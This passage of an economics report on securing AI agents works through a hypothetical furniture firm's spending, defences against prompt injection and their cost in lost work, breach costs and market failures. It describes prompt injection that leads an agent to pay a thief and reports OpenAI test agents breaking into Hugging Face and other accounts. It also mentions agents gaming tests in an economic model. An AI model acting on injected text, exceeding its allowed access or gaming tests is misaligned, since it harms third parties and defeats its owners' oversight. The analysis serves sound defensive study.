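| $100,000 | $347,000 | 11% |
| $200,000 | $432,000 | 16% |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | 25% |
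| $1,000,000 | $414,000 | 35% |
| $2,000,000 | $0 | 50% |

As security gets more expensive, Larkfield at first spends more but is still less safe. Once the price passes $500,000, it starts to spend less. Much of the cost of securing an agent is the value of the work it no longer does, which doesn't appear on an invoice.

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that researchers published in 2025, shows why. It splits the agent into two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The other reads emails and web pages but can't use any tools. Text in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan, whether it's malicious or legitimate. A CaMeL version of Larkfield's inbox agent would have to plan its steps before reading the complaint, so if the customer was writing about two orders, the plan might cover only one.

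In the main configuration of the original tests, an agent defended by CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, report that the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with newer models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents had to share. The average loss across five models was 21.6 points. The two strongest models lost 13.4 points on average, with GPT-5.5 falling from 87.5% to 82.1% and Claude Fable 5 from 88.4% to 67.0%.

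Tests with planted attacks show that other defences have drawbacks too. The rows come from different test sets and models, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Defence | Source | Attacks that still succeed | Ordinary tasks completed without the defence | Ordinary tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on GPT-4.1 | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| CaMeL on GPT-5.5 | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
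| Progent, which writes access rules for each task | Yu and colleagues | 5.6% | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, which turns a written policy into fixed rules | Yu and colleagues | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |

Yu and colleagues developed NOMOS themselves, and they used only 16 banking tasks for this comparison, so its smaller loss could be luck. In one task that illustrates this loss, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. NOMOS allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. This account number appears only in the file, so NOMOS blocks the real payment as well as the attacker's.

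*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) is more encouraging. A filter that picks the relevant tools before the agent starts work cut the attack success rate to 6.5% without reducing the share of ordinary tasks completed. A classifier that looks for injected text allowed slightly more attacks, 7.9%, and cut task completion from 67.1% to 42.1%. A firm that buys the wrong defence can therefore lose much of its agent's useful work and get no better protection. The tool filter would do less for Larkfield's inbox agent, though, because honest refunds need the same tool a thief would use.

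The choice is harder with the strongest models. In the test with planted attacks, GPT-5.5 resisted every one without CaMeL, so adding the defence prevented no attacks and lowered performance on ordinary work by 13.4 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on the model's own resistance, since attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model in large public trials.

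A perfect defence would save Larkfield at most $794,000 a year, the total of its spending on ordinary controls and its remaining losses. If the defence made its agents fail another 13.4% of their tasks, Larkfield should buy it only if the full set of tasks were worth less than about $5.9 million a year. Above that, it would lose more in unfinished work than it saved.

Defences can also slow agents down. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that undefended agents took about 11 to 14 seconds per task. With CaMeL, they took ten to a hundred times as long, and with *AttriGuard*'s own method, about three times as long. A few extra minutes would bother a customer in a live chat, though perhaps not one waiting for an email.

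A firm could have a person decide each time the agent needs more access. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most defences can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads, and that some need human help to handle them. The firm would then be paying wages it had hoped to save. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* adds that users are likely to approve broad increases in access just to get on with their work.

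Some controls barely reduce the work an agent can do, such as a cap on refunds at Larkfield. Firms lose much more work when they restrict agents that must read strangers' text and then decide for themselves what to do, which are also the agents firms most want.

### Why logging carries legal risk

Logs may cost a firm less than other controls because they don't stop an agent from doing anything, but they may contain private information, and the firm may not know whether the law allows it to keep them. The International Center for Law & Economics makes this argument in comments to NIST, the American standards agency. It calls the problem the "Telemetry Paradox" because the detailed records that would reveal an attack also increase the firm's risk of liability under privacy law.

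One of its examples is a hospital whose agent processes insurance claims. To spot prompt injection, the hospital needs a record of each tool the agent called and why. Those records can include patients' health details, which American law requires the hospital to keep to a minimum. European data-protection law may also apply if some patients are European. A software company that runs an agent for many customers has, in practice, one shared log, but each customer's contract may set its own deadline for deleting it.

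The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires suitable security measures but also limits how much data a firm collects and how long it keeps it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards, but it ordered the alcohol-delivery firm Drizly to delete data it no longer needed. ICLE argues that logging too little and logging too much pose unequal risks to a firm, because too little causes losses that are spread out and hard to trace, while too much can lead to a specific lawsuit or fine.

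ICLE uses the Gordon–Loeb model to conclude that legal doubt makes firms log less. Larkfield's figures give a similar result. Suppose every dollar of controls needs another dollar of legal review. Halving the chance of a breach then costs $200,000, and Larkfield's best spending rises from $347,000 to $432,000. Only half of that buys controls, so Larkfield has $216,000 worth of protection instead of $347,000, and a 16% chance of a breach. A survey of security budgets would show Larkfield spending more, even though it is less protected.

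It is unclear how large this effect is in practice. ICLE supports its case with evidence from other markets, such as a study which found that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of the Google Play store. It accepts that some limits on logging protect people, since detailed records are worth stealing. It mainly proposes that NIST define which records security requires, so that firms can keep basic entries such as tool calls and error codes without fear. Smaller firms would probably gain most, because a large company can spread the cost of a legal opinion over hundreds of agents, while a small firm like Larkfield has only a few.

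## Who else pays when an agent is compromised or misbehaves?

An agent that goes wrong can hurt people who had no say in how the firm set it up, such as Larkfield's customers and suppliers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent whose harmful order affects the vendor, a rival firm, the manufacturer and, if the product matters for safety, workers. *Delegation Rights* (2026) adds that platforms may face fraud, privacy leaks and extra load on their systems when agents use people's accounts there.

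### How far Larkfield falls short

Suppose a breach of Larkfield's agents costs outsiders $12 million on top of the $4 million it costs Larkfield. The formula for the best spending stays the same, but the loss is now $16 million:

√(100,000 × 0.5 × 16,000,000) − 100,000 ≈ $794,000

| Each year | Larkfield spends $347,000 | Larkfield spends $794,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 11% | 5.6% |
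| Larkfield's spending plus its own expected loss | $794,000 | $1,018,000 |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $1,342,000 | $671,000 |
| Total cost to everyone | $2,136,000 | $1,689,000 |

The higher security spending would leave Larkfield $224,000 a year worse off and save outsiders $671,000. In principle, the outsiders could pay Larkfield to spend more and still be better off. But if 100,000 customers and suppliers shared that saving equally, each would gain less than $7 a year, so few of them would take the time to find out what a furniture shop's agents can do.

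Under-investment matters more when outsiders' losses are large relative to the firm's own. If outsiders lost only $4 million, the socially optimal spending would be $532,000, and Larkfield's decision to stop at $347,000 would cost society about $77,000 a year. If they lost $36 million, the optimum would be $1.3 million and stopping short would cost $2.1 million a year. An agent that can damage only its owner's business is therefore a much smaller problem for society than one that holds other people's records or money, even if both firms neglect security equally.

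### When a firm rationally spends nothing

In Choi's model, a firm defends its AI only if λθ (loss severity times AI capability) is above 1, so ignoring outsiders' losses can reduce defence to zero. With λ at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, the product is 0.75 and the firm spends nothing. If outsiders lose as much from a breach as the firm does, counting everyone's losses doubles λ and raises the product to 1.5. The best defence is then √1.5 − 1, or about 0.22 units for each unit of AI deployed, which would still leave about 82% of the extra exposure from AI undefended.

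The firm would also use too much AI. When its readiness to use AI well (μ) is 2, it would deploy 2.75 units, while the social optimum is 2.05. Choi considers a regulator who can limit deployment but can't make the firm defend what it deploys. In this example, the best limit is 2.00 units, which would achieve about 73% of the gain from setting both deployment and defence.

In Choi's illustrative figures for healthcare, outsiders lose 1.5 times as much as the firm, which makes the best limit zero. The model includes harm to outsiders but no benefits to them, a serious omission for a hospital whose agents might help patients.

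### A break-in that another company had to repair

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company replaced credentials, rebuilt compromised machines, brought in outside forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their access tokens. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, staff rebuilt any system they had doubts about, which came to about a third of the company's infrastructure.

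OpenAI (2026) found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would notify the services' owners. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the models accessed an account belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform.

Hugging Face did the rebuilding itself. OpenAI helped with the investigation, gave Hugging Face's staff access to its models for cyber defence, and tightened its own controls, which slowed its research somewhat. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done, but OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, as Constantin reports in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). Delangue wanted the computing power to help Hugging Face's community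 build defences, so the $100 million isn't an estimate of the damage. Neither company's statement includes an estimate of the loss.

Hugging Face's CEO, Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI over the hack, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A public-interest law group did sue in September, as Lotz reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says it has no merit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). Such an order would not compensate anyone for the Hugging Face hack. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists liability among the unresolved questions.

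Some losses are spread too thinly for anyone to seek compensation. If 100,000 users each spent ten minutes replacing their tokens, they would lose almost 17,000 hours in total.

A victim seeking compensation also has to know who is responsible. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later. Even when the firm behind an agent is known, several others may have contributed to the harm. In the purchasing example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the causes include the vendor's web page, the software that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the agent's authority to place orders, and a review schedule that let the order repeat. Without a record of these steps, nobody can work out how much of the loss each party should bear.

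### When each firm's risk depends on the other's

Hugging Face had no agent putting OpenAI at risk in return, but many firms that do business together could endanger each other. Economists call it interdependent security when one firm's risk depends on how well other firms protect themselves. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal set out the standard model in *Interdependent Security* (2003), with airlines as a leading example. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still take on a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

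Suppose two of Larkfield's suppliers, a timber yard and a cushion maker, have ordering agents that exchange messages. Securing an agent costs $150,000 a year. An unsecured agent has a 20% chance of being breached by outside attackers. An unsecured partner has a 50% chance of passing on an attack. This can be higher than the partner's own 20% chance of a breach because hidden instructions may pass through its agent without harming it. A breach by either route costs a firm $1 million, at most once a year.

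| Expected yearly cost (timber yard / cushion maker) | Cushion maker secures | Cushion maker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Timber yard secures | $150,000 / $150,000 | $650,000 / $200,000 |
| Timber yard doesn't | $200,000 / $650,000 | $600,000 / $600,000 |

When neither firm is secure, each expects to lose $200,000 from direct attacks. In the 80% of years without a direct breach, each firm still has a 50% chance of losing $1 million through its partner, which adds $400,000 to its expected loss.

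If the cushion maker has secured its agent, the timber yard should secure its own, because doing so costs $150,000 and leaving it unsecured costs $200,000. If the cushion maker hasn't, securing would raise the timber yard's cost from $600,000 to $650,000. Stopping direct attacks is then worth only $100,000, because half the time an attack through the partner would cause the loss anyway. It is therefore stable for both firms to secure their agents or for neither to, though each firm's cost is four times as high if neither does.

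Two firms can escape the bad outcome fairly easily if they talk to each other. The timber yard can secure its agent first and show that it has done so, and the cushion maker will then save money by following. This stops working if security costs more than $200,000. At costs between $200,000 and $600,000, both firms would still be better off if both were secure, but each would save money by leaving its own agent unsecured.

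Having more partners also makes securing an agent harder to justify. With ten partners, each with a 10% chance of passing on an attack while unsecured, the timber yard benefits from spending $150,000 to secure its own agent only if at least eight of them have already secured theirs, and they may also be waiting for others to go first.

When firms use agents, their own controls often stop some of the attacks that arrive through a partner, although the game assumes they stop none. For example, a payment system that blocks payments to new bank accounts will block them whether the request comes from a stranger or a partner's agent. If the timber yard's controls stopped even a fifth of the attacks coming through its partner, securing its agent would bring its total cost to $550,000 instead of $600,000, and it would do so whatever the cushion maker did. The bad outcome is more likely where firms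 filter messages from strangers but trust anything a partner's agent sends.

### Weakest links and best shots

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Hal Varian showed that the free-rider problem depends on how firms' efforts combine. In the weakest-link case, the least careful firm determines everyone's protection. Agents fit this case when several firms share a system that trusts every member's agent, because an attacker needs to fool only one agent.

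Suppose Larkfield shares such a system with a small delivery firm. The delivery firm faces the same 50% chance of a breach and the same price of controls, but it would lose only $500,000, so it does best to spend $58,000 on security. Larkfield gains nothing by spending more than that, because the chance of a breach would stay at 32%. Larkfield would do better to pay the delivery firm the extra $158,000 it needs for both firms to spend $216,000. The chance of a breach would then fall to 16%, and Larkfield would save about $316,000 a year even after that payment.

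In the best-shot case, the most successful effort protects everyone. For example, if someone finds and reports a flaw in a widely used model, all its customers are protected once the provider fixes it for them. An appendix to *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) analyses a similar game, in which two firms can each buy a safeguard and both are protected if either one works. Suppose each firm values protection at $300,000, and a safeguard costs $100,000 if it is certain to work or $36,000 if it has a 60% chance of working. In one stable outcome, one firm pays $100,000 and the other pays nothing. In another, both buy the 60% version, and there is a 16% chance that neither works. The firms' combined payoff is higher in the first outcome, but each would prefer the other to pay.

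Research into failures that affect many agents at once is only partly a best-shot case, because a good model of such failures would probably need incident data from many firms. Trout and colleagues argue that everyone would benefit from this modelling but no single firm gains enough to fund it. They expect that no more than fifty people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full time.

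Many of Larkfield's own controls fit neither case. For example, its refund cap protects Larkfield no matter how careless the delivery firm is, but it doesn't protect the delivery firm.

### Attackers who move to another target

One firm's security spending can also make others less safe. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker who picks the target with the highest expected value. When one firm strengthens its defences, the attacker turns to another, so firms spend too much on avoiding being the target. The paper also argues that firms spend too little on combining warning signs of attacks across organisations, but it bases this conclusion on an analogy rather than a formal game between firms.

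Attackers would have to move to other shops very often to reverse the earlier result for Larkfield. Preventing a breach saves Larkfield $4 million and everyone together $16 million. If more than 75% of the breaches it prevented happened at a similar shop instead, with similar losses, the saving to everyone would fall below $4 million and Larkfield's $347,000 would be too much. A criminal who planned to spend weeks on one company might well move to another, but one who emails the same hidden instructions to 10,000 shops is already attacking all of them, so Larkfield's defences don't send more attacks to the others.

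### Checking work when others bear the errors

An agent that makes mistakes without being attacked raises the same problem, because someone has to pay to check its work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) assume that tasks keep getting cheaper to automate as computing improves, while checking stays expensive because human time is limited. More work then becomes cheap for agents to do but too expensive for people to check. Firms still find it profitable to use agents for this work, because they keep the gains while others share the risk.

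Suppose a task has a 5% chance of an error that does $200 of harm, and a clerk can catch every such error for $4 a task. Each check prevents $10 of expected harm, so it is worth the $4. But a firm that bears only a quarter of the harm, as Larkfield does in a breach, would avoid only $2.50 of expected loss by paying for the check, so it skips it. A cheaper agent doesn't change this comparison, but it probably leads the firm to automate more tasks without checking them.

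Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become scarcer, since people learn to judge difficult work by first doing the routine work that agents are taking over. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because the two systems may share blind spots. Their assumption that checking needs human time seems too strong for simple actions, since ordinary code can confirm at almost no cost that a refund is going to the original card. The assumption is more convincing for a long contract or a complicated design, where only an expert may spot the mistake.

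### Risks that all firms share

An agent can slightly increase a risk that every firm faces. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models agents that divert some of their computing capacity from their owner's work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Owners can't directly control how agents divide their capacity. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the higher the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. Each firm is so small that it treats this chance as fixed. If 1,000 equal firms shared the loss, each would bear only a thousandth of the risk it added.

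Falling wages partly limit diversion. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want to hire less and wages fall. Lower wages make the next unit of useful AI more profitable, and because the agents in the model put some weight on profit, they divert less. But the common loss reduces profits without reducing the agent's test score. If it would destroy 40% of output, raising its chance from 10% to 30% would cut the expected reward for useful work by about 8% and make diversion more attractive. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Falling wages wouldn't help against prompt injection, since a thief who has taken over an agent doesn't care about its owner's profits.

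With one sector, and under certain conditions, firms install too much AI, and people would be better off if all firms cut back slightly. Pinter finds an example of the opposite with two sectors. More AI in making consumer devices makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which encourages software agents to do more useful work, and total diversion falls. More checking doesn't always help either. If all firms check their agents more without changing how much AI they have, wages rise and useful AI becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the benefit. Pinter finds that people can be better off if all firms together shift a little spending from AI capacity to checking.

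Pinter mentions the Hugging Face attack as an example of agents harming another firm but doesn't use it to estimate the risk. The numbers came from asking frontier AI models for plausible values. The models' central answers imply little diversion for now, while more pessimistic ones imply much larger losses. These answers are weak evidence about the size of the risk.

In finance, one institution's failure can cause others. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) apply Kunreuther and Heal's reasoning to institutions whose agents can spread problems to one another. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but speak only for themselves, prove that each institution spends too little on prevention, by a margin proportional to how far its failures spread. As a rough illustration, if each failure causes an average of 0.5 others, one initial failure leads to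 two in total, and an institution that counts only its own loss ignores half the damage. If each failure causes an average of 0.8 others, the total is five, and the institution ignores four-fifths of the damage.

Nagaraj and Lee use "prevention" to mean limits set in advance, such as removing an agent's power to take a disastrous action. They assume reviewers can't catch an irreversible action in time, so monitoring can't replace prevention in their model. A bank could give reviewers time by holding every large payment for an hour, but that delay would itself be a preventive control. The model's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call fitting it to real data the main open problem.

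## How much does a breach cost the firm that allowed it?

A breach usually costs the firm a modest sum, but occasionally it costs enough to destroy the firm. Larkfield's private optimum was calculated from an invented loss of $4 million. If real firms lose that much, they have a strong reason to protect their agents even if they ignore the harm to others. Agents are too new to have a long record of losses, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary data breaches and software flaws.

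### What a typical incident costs

Sasha Romanosky estimated in 2016 that a typical breach cost a firm about $200,000, based on some 12,000 incidents that the company Advisen had compiled for insurers. That was roughly a typical company's yearly security budget, and most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue, according to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016). Companies lost more to fraud, theft and bad debt.

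Romanosky had cost figures for only 921 of the incidents. The American cybersecurity agency reproduces them in CISA's *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020).

| Type of incident | Number | Average cost | Median cost | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach | 602 | $5.9 million | $170,000 | $572 million |
| Security incident | 36 | $9.2 million | $330,000 | $100 million |
| Privacy violation | 234 | $10.1 million | $1.3 million | $750 million |
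| Phishing or skimming | 49 | $20.0 million | $150,000 | $710 million |
| All | 921 | $7.8 million | $250,000 | $750 million |

Half of the incidents cost less than $250,000, yet the average is about 30 times that. One phishing case accounts for over 70% of the total cost of phishing incidents, and without it their average would fall from $20 million to about $5.6 million. The average for 103 public-sector incidents rose from $2 million to $7.3 million when CISA corrected one entry, adding the full price of credit monitoring after the breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which holds the records of US government staff. A manager can therefore learn little from an average such as IBM's $4.99 million about what the next breach will probably cost.

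More recent figures conflict on whether incidents are still cheap. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which CISA sponsored and which uses a later version of the same database, reports that since 2008 the median loss has risen from $190,000 to almost $3 million and costs have grown eightfold as a share of revenue. But according to CISA, the 2020 edition gave a median of $196,000 for 2009 to 2019. Either costs rose very quickly after 2019, or the mix of incidents with a known cost has changed.

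Insurance claims point to lower losses. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that only 66 of 8,936 claims from companies with revenue under $2 billion (0.7%) reached $5 million, compared with 56 of 235 claims (24%) from larger companies. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the smallest claims in the study were under $1,000 and the largest over $500 million. The two sources can both be right, because Cyentia Institute counts incidents that reached the public record, while insurers also see small incidents that never make the news. The claims are probably the better guide for a small retailer, so $4 million is a high figure for Larkfield, and the example may overstate how much such a firm would choose to spend.

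Romanosky suggested that the low costs could mean either that firms lack a strong incentive to spend more on security or that they may already be spending the right amount. The second conclusion holds only if "the right amount" means what is best for the firm itself. Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, objects that the figures leave out other people's losses, and he sees a market failure that governments should correct.

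### Why a firm learns little from its own breaches

The average cost of a breach, including ruinous cases, is the right number for calculating expected loss, but a firm can hardly learn it from experience.

Suppose Larkfield's $4 million is an average, with 95% of breaches costing the firm $200,000 and the other 5% costing $76.2 million. A manager who has been through three breaches has an 86% chance of having seen only $200,000 ones. With the controls that $347,000 buys, Larkfield would suffer a $76.2 million breach about once in 180 years.

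A firm also can't lose more than it is worth. If Larkfield is worth $20 million, a $76.2 million breach bankrupts it, and its creditors go unpaid for the rest. Counting that breach as a $20 million loss lowers the average to $1.19 million.

| What Larkfield takes a breach to cost | Its best spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (the cheap kind) | $0 | 50% |
| $250,000 (Romanosky's median) | $12,000 | 45% |
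| $1.19 million (average, up to the firm's own worth) | $144,000 | 20% |
| $4 million (full average) | $347,000 | 11% |

If Larkfield judged by the cheap breaches, it would be making a mistake that better data could correct. But Larkfield can't lose more than it owns, and stopping at $144,000 for that reason would not be a mistake.

### What share prices add

Invoices and insurance claims don't include some of the damage, such as the loss of customers who leave. For publicly traded companies, researchers try to capture that damage with an event study, which measures how much the share price moved when the news came out, after adjusting for overall market movements.

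Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, worked out each company's usual relation to the market from a period of trading that ended about a week before the announcement. The abnormal return on a given day is then

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

where R is the return on the company's shares, Rₘ is the market's return, and α and β describe the usual relation. If α is zero and β is 1.2, a share should rise 1.2% on a day when the market rises 1%. If it rises only 0.5%, its abnormal return is −0.7%. Researchers add up these returns over the days around the announcement and average them across companies.

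In 79 breaches between 2000 and early 2006, the average abnormal stock return for the firms involved was −0.41% on the day of the announcement and −0.58% over that day and the next. After five days, the cumulative return was slightly positive and no longer distinguishable from zero. Shares in ChoicePoint, a data broker that let criminals obtain over 163,000 people's credit records, fell further, from $46.01 to $37.64 within weeks, but had recovered a year later.

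Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found more lasting damage in a larger study, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*. They argue that a successful attack shouldn't hurt a company's reputation if investors already understood its cyber risk. They collected 307 attacks on American companies between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders obtained personal information, and could use 165 of them to study share prices. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.84%. It was −1.09% where the attackers took financial information, such as card numbers, and in the other 47 cases the fall was too small to tell from chance.

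Kamiya and colleagues also estimated that the lost market value far exceeded companies' out-of-pocket costs, which were only about 1% of it in a subsample of 75 attacks. That percentage is unreliable and much too low. They chose the 75 attacks because the share price had fallen, so chance declines are counted as damage, and they had cost figures for only 21 of them.

The newest work casts doubt on whether the average incident moves share prices at all. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues examined incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found an average abnormal return of −0.89%, much like the earlier figures. But victims are often similar companies whose shares move together, so each incident provides less information than an independent one would, and prices swing more widely around an incident. After correcting for both, they could no longer rule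 out chance as the explanation. Data breaches still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3%, as did the health sector, at 5.2%. In Europe, Ford (2023) found only weak evidence that share prices fell after 45 data breaches.

Turning these percentages into dollars is risky. When Acquisti and colleagues multiplied the average fall by the average company's value, they got a loss of over $140 million. When they calculated each company's loss separately, the average was about $10 million, because some of the biggest companies had lost hardly any of their value. Both later studies include estimates of a billion dollars or more per breach, which could have the same weakness.

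Event studies can't cover a firm like Larkfield, which has no share price. They are also poor at detecting moderate losses in large companies. A $5 million loss is 0.01% of the value of a $50 billion company, whose share price may move by 1% on a quiet day. The studies also cover only incidents that became public. An opinion article in The Hill cites research suggesting that companies tend to withhold news of the more damaging ones, in which case the true average loss would be higher than the studies find.

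Large companies seem to learn something from a bad breach. Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that had lost financial information with similar companies that had suffered no attack, over the three years before and after. The victims' boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk across the company, and the share of chief executives' pay that came from bonuses fell by 5 points. Sales growth fell by about 3 points, mostly at large companies and retailers. The study did not measure whether security spending rose, and a board can set up a risk committee without buying new security controls.

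### Does forced disclosure raise the cost?

Customers and investors can't punish a breach they never hear about. In Acquisti and colleagues' sample, listed companies reported 3 breaches in 2004 and 51 in 2005. They think that disclosure had increased rather than breaches, and they credit a Californian law requiring companies to notify the people affected. They date that law to January 2005, but it took effect in July 2003, so the publicity over ChoicePoint in early 2005 and the similar laws that other states then passed seem more likely causes of the jump.

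Laws requiring firms to disclose data breaches appear to have reduced identity theft a little. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws in different years, so the paper compares changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one. It estimates that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. Some of the reduction may have come from people freezing their credit after receiving a letter, rather than from companies improving their security.

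Larkfield's figures suggest that disclosure would improve security only slightly. If letters, a helpline and legal advice add $500,000 to the cost of a breach, the best amount for Larkfield to spend on security rises from $347,000 to $374,000, and the chance of a breach falls from 11.2% to 10.5%. Disclosure would have to raise Larkfield's own loss from a breach from $4 million to $16 million before the firm would spend the socially optimal $794,000. Fines might add more to the loss than letters do. Ford found that shares fell by 1% on average over three days when regulators announced fines under the GDPR, though there were only 25 cases.

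Disclosure has worked better on software companies, which can respond at once to news of a flaw. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007), Telang and Wattal found that a software company lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when a flaw in its product became public. It lost more if it had no patch ready, which gives companies a reason to fix flaws before they are announced.

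*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) found that publishing a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Until a flaw is published, a slow company mostly leaves its customers to carry the risk without knowing it, but afterwards they know whom to blame. Publication also informs attackers, so publishing before a patch exists can cause the very losses it should prevent. Researchers therefore commonly give the company a private deadline first.

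### What carries over to agents

Notification laws apply to leaked data, but an agent can do a lot of damage without leaking any. If Larkfield's agent forwards customers' messages to a thief, the firm may have to notify those customers, though in many American states only if the messages contained something like a card or social security number. If the agent instead pays false refunds for a month, no customer data has leaked, so the firm doesn't have to notify anyone under these laws. Such a loss also builds up gradually, so an event study has no announcement day to examine.

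The cause can also be harder to establish, because a successful prompt injection depends on the model, the tools and the permissions together, whereas a software flaw sits in one product that its maker can patch. Publishing a working attack could still push the model provider to retrain the model, or the agent developer to add an approval step, but each can blame the other. Investors may accept that excuse. In the 17 cases where Acquisti and colleagues found that an outside company was responsible, shares rose slightly on average on the day of the announcement, although the difference was not statistically significant once they allowed for other factors.

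Several reporting duties reach some agent incidents:

- The GDPR, as the EU adopted it, gives firms 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It covers the destruction of data as well as leaks, so an agent that wipes a customer database could trigger it.
- A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material, meaning important to investors.
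- The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents, but an ordinary customer-service agent isn't in that class. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers flaws in digital products that attackers are already exploiting.
- A law that California passed in 2025 makes developers of the most powerful models report critical safety incidents, which it defines mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

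Larkfield is a small, unlisted firm. If its agent paid $50,000 in false refunds but leaked no data, Larkfield would probably have no duty to report the loss under any of these rules. Other shops using the same agent would then have no warning, and the agent developer might never learn that its product had failed.

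## Why can buyers not tell a secure agent from an insecure one?

Larkfield could avoid some losses by buying a secure agent, but it usually can't tell which agents are secure. Two agents can answer the same email equally well in a sales demonstration, even if one would ignore the hidden lines in the chair complaint and the other would obey them and pay the thief. The developer of the more secure agent therefore struggles to charge more for it, and has little reason to build it.

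### How hidden quality drives down the price

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) described this problem in used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good, but a buyer can't tell, so good cars and bad ones ("lemons") sell at the same price. Owners of good cars won't accept that price, so most of the cars left on the market are lemons. Anderson used the argument to explain why bad security products drive out good ones even where many firms compete.

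Suppose half the agents on sale are secure and half are insecure. A secure agent is worth $100,000 to a buyer and costs the developer $80,000. An insecure one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. In the table, buyers pay what they think an agent is worth.

| What buyers know or believe | Price | Profit on a secure agent | Profit on an insecure agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can tell the two apart | $100,000 or $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
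| Half are secure, but they can't tell which | $70,000 | –$10,000 | $40,000 |
| All are insecure | $40,000 | –$40,000 | $10,000 |
| All are secure (wrongly) | $100,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |

Buyers who can't tell secure agents from insecure ones pay at most the average, $70,000. That doesn't cover the cost of a secure agent, so the developers of secure agents leave the market. Once buyers realise that only insecure agents remain, the price falls to $40,000 or less. Trusting buyers don't solve this problem, because a developer then earns $50,000 more by leaving the security out.

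If a share q of the agents is secure, buyers will pay up to $40,000 + $60,000 × q for an agent. That reaches $80,000 when q is two-thirds, and above that share secure agents can stay on the market. Even then, each developer could save $50,000 an agent by cutting security before buyers noticed.

In Akerlof's most extreme case, nobody trades. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2, and buyers value the average car at three-quarters of its price. AI agents still sell, probably because even an insecure one saves a lot of staff time.

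An incident with Larkfield's first inbox agent would cost the company $800,000. An agent that lowered the yearly chance of an incident from 20% to 12.5% would therefore be worth $60,000 a year more to Larkfield, on average. It would also save customers and suppliers $75,000 a year, but Larkfield wouldn't pay for that benefit even if it could see exactly how secure each agent was.

### Do developers know any better?

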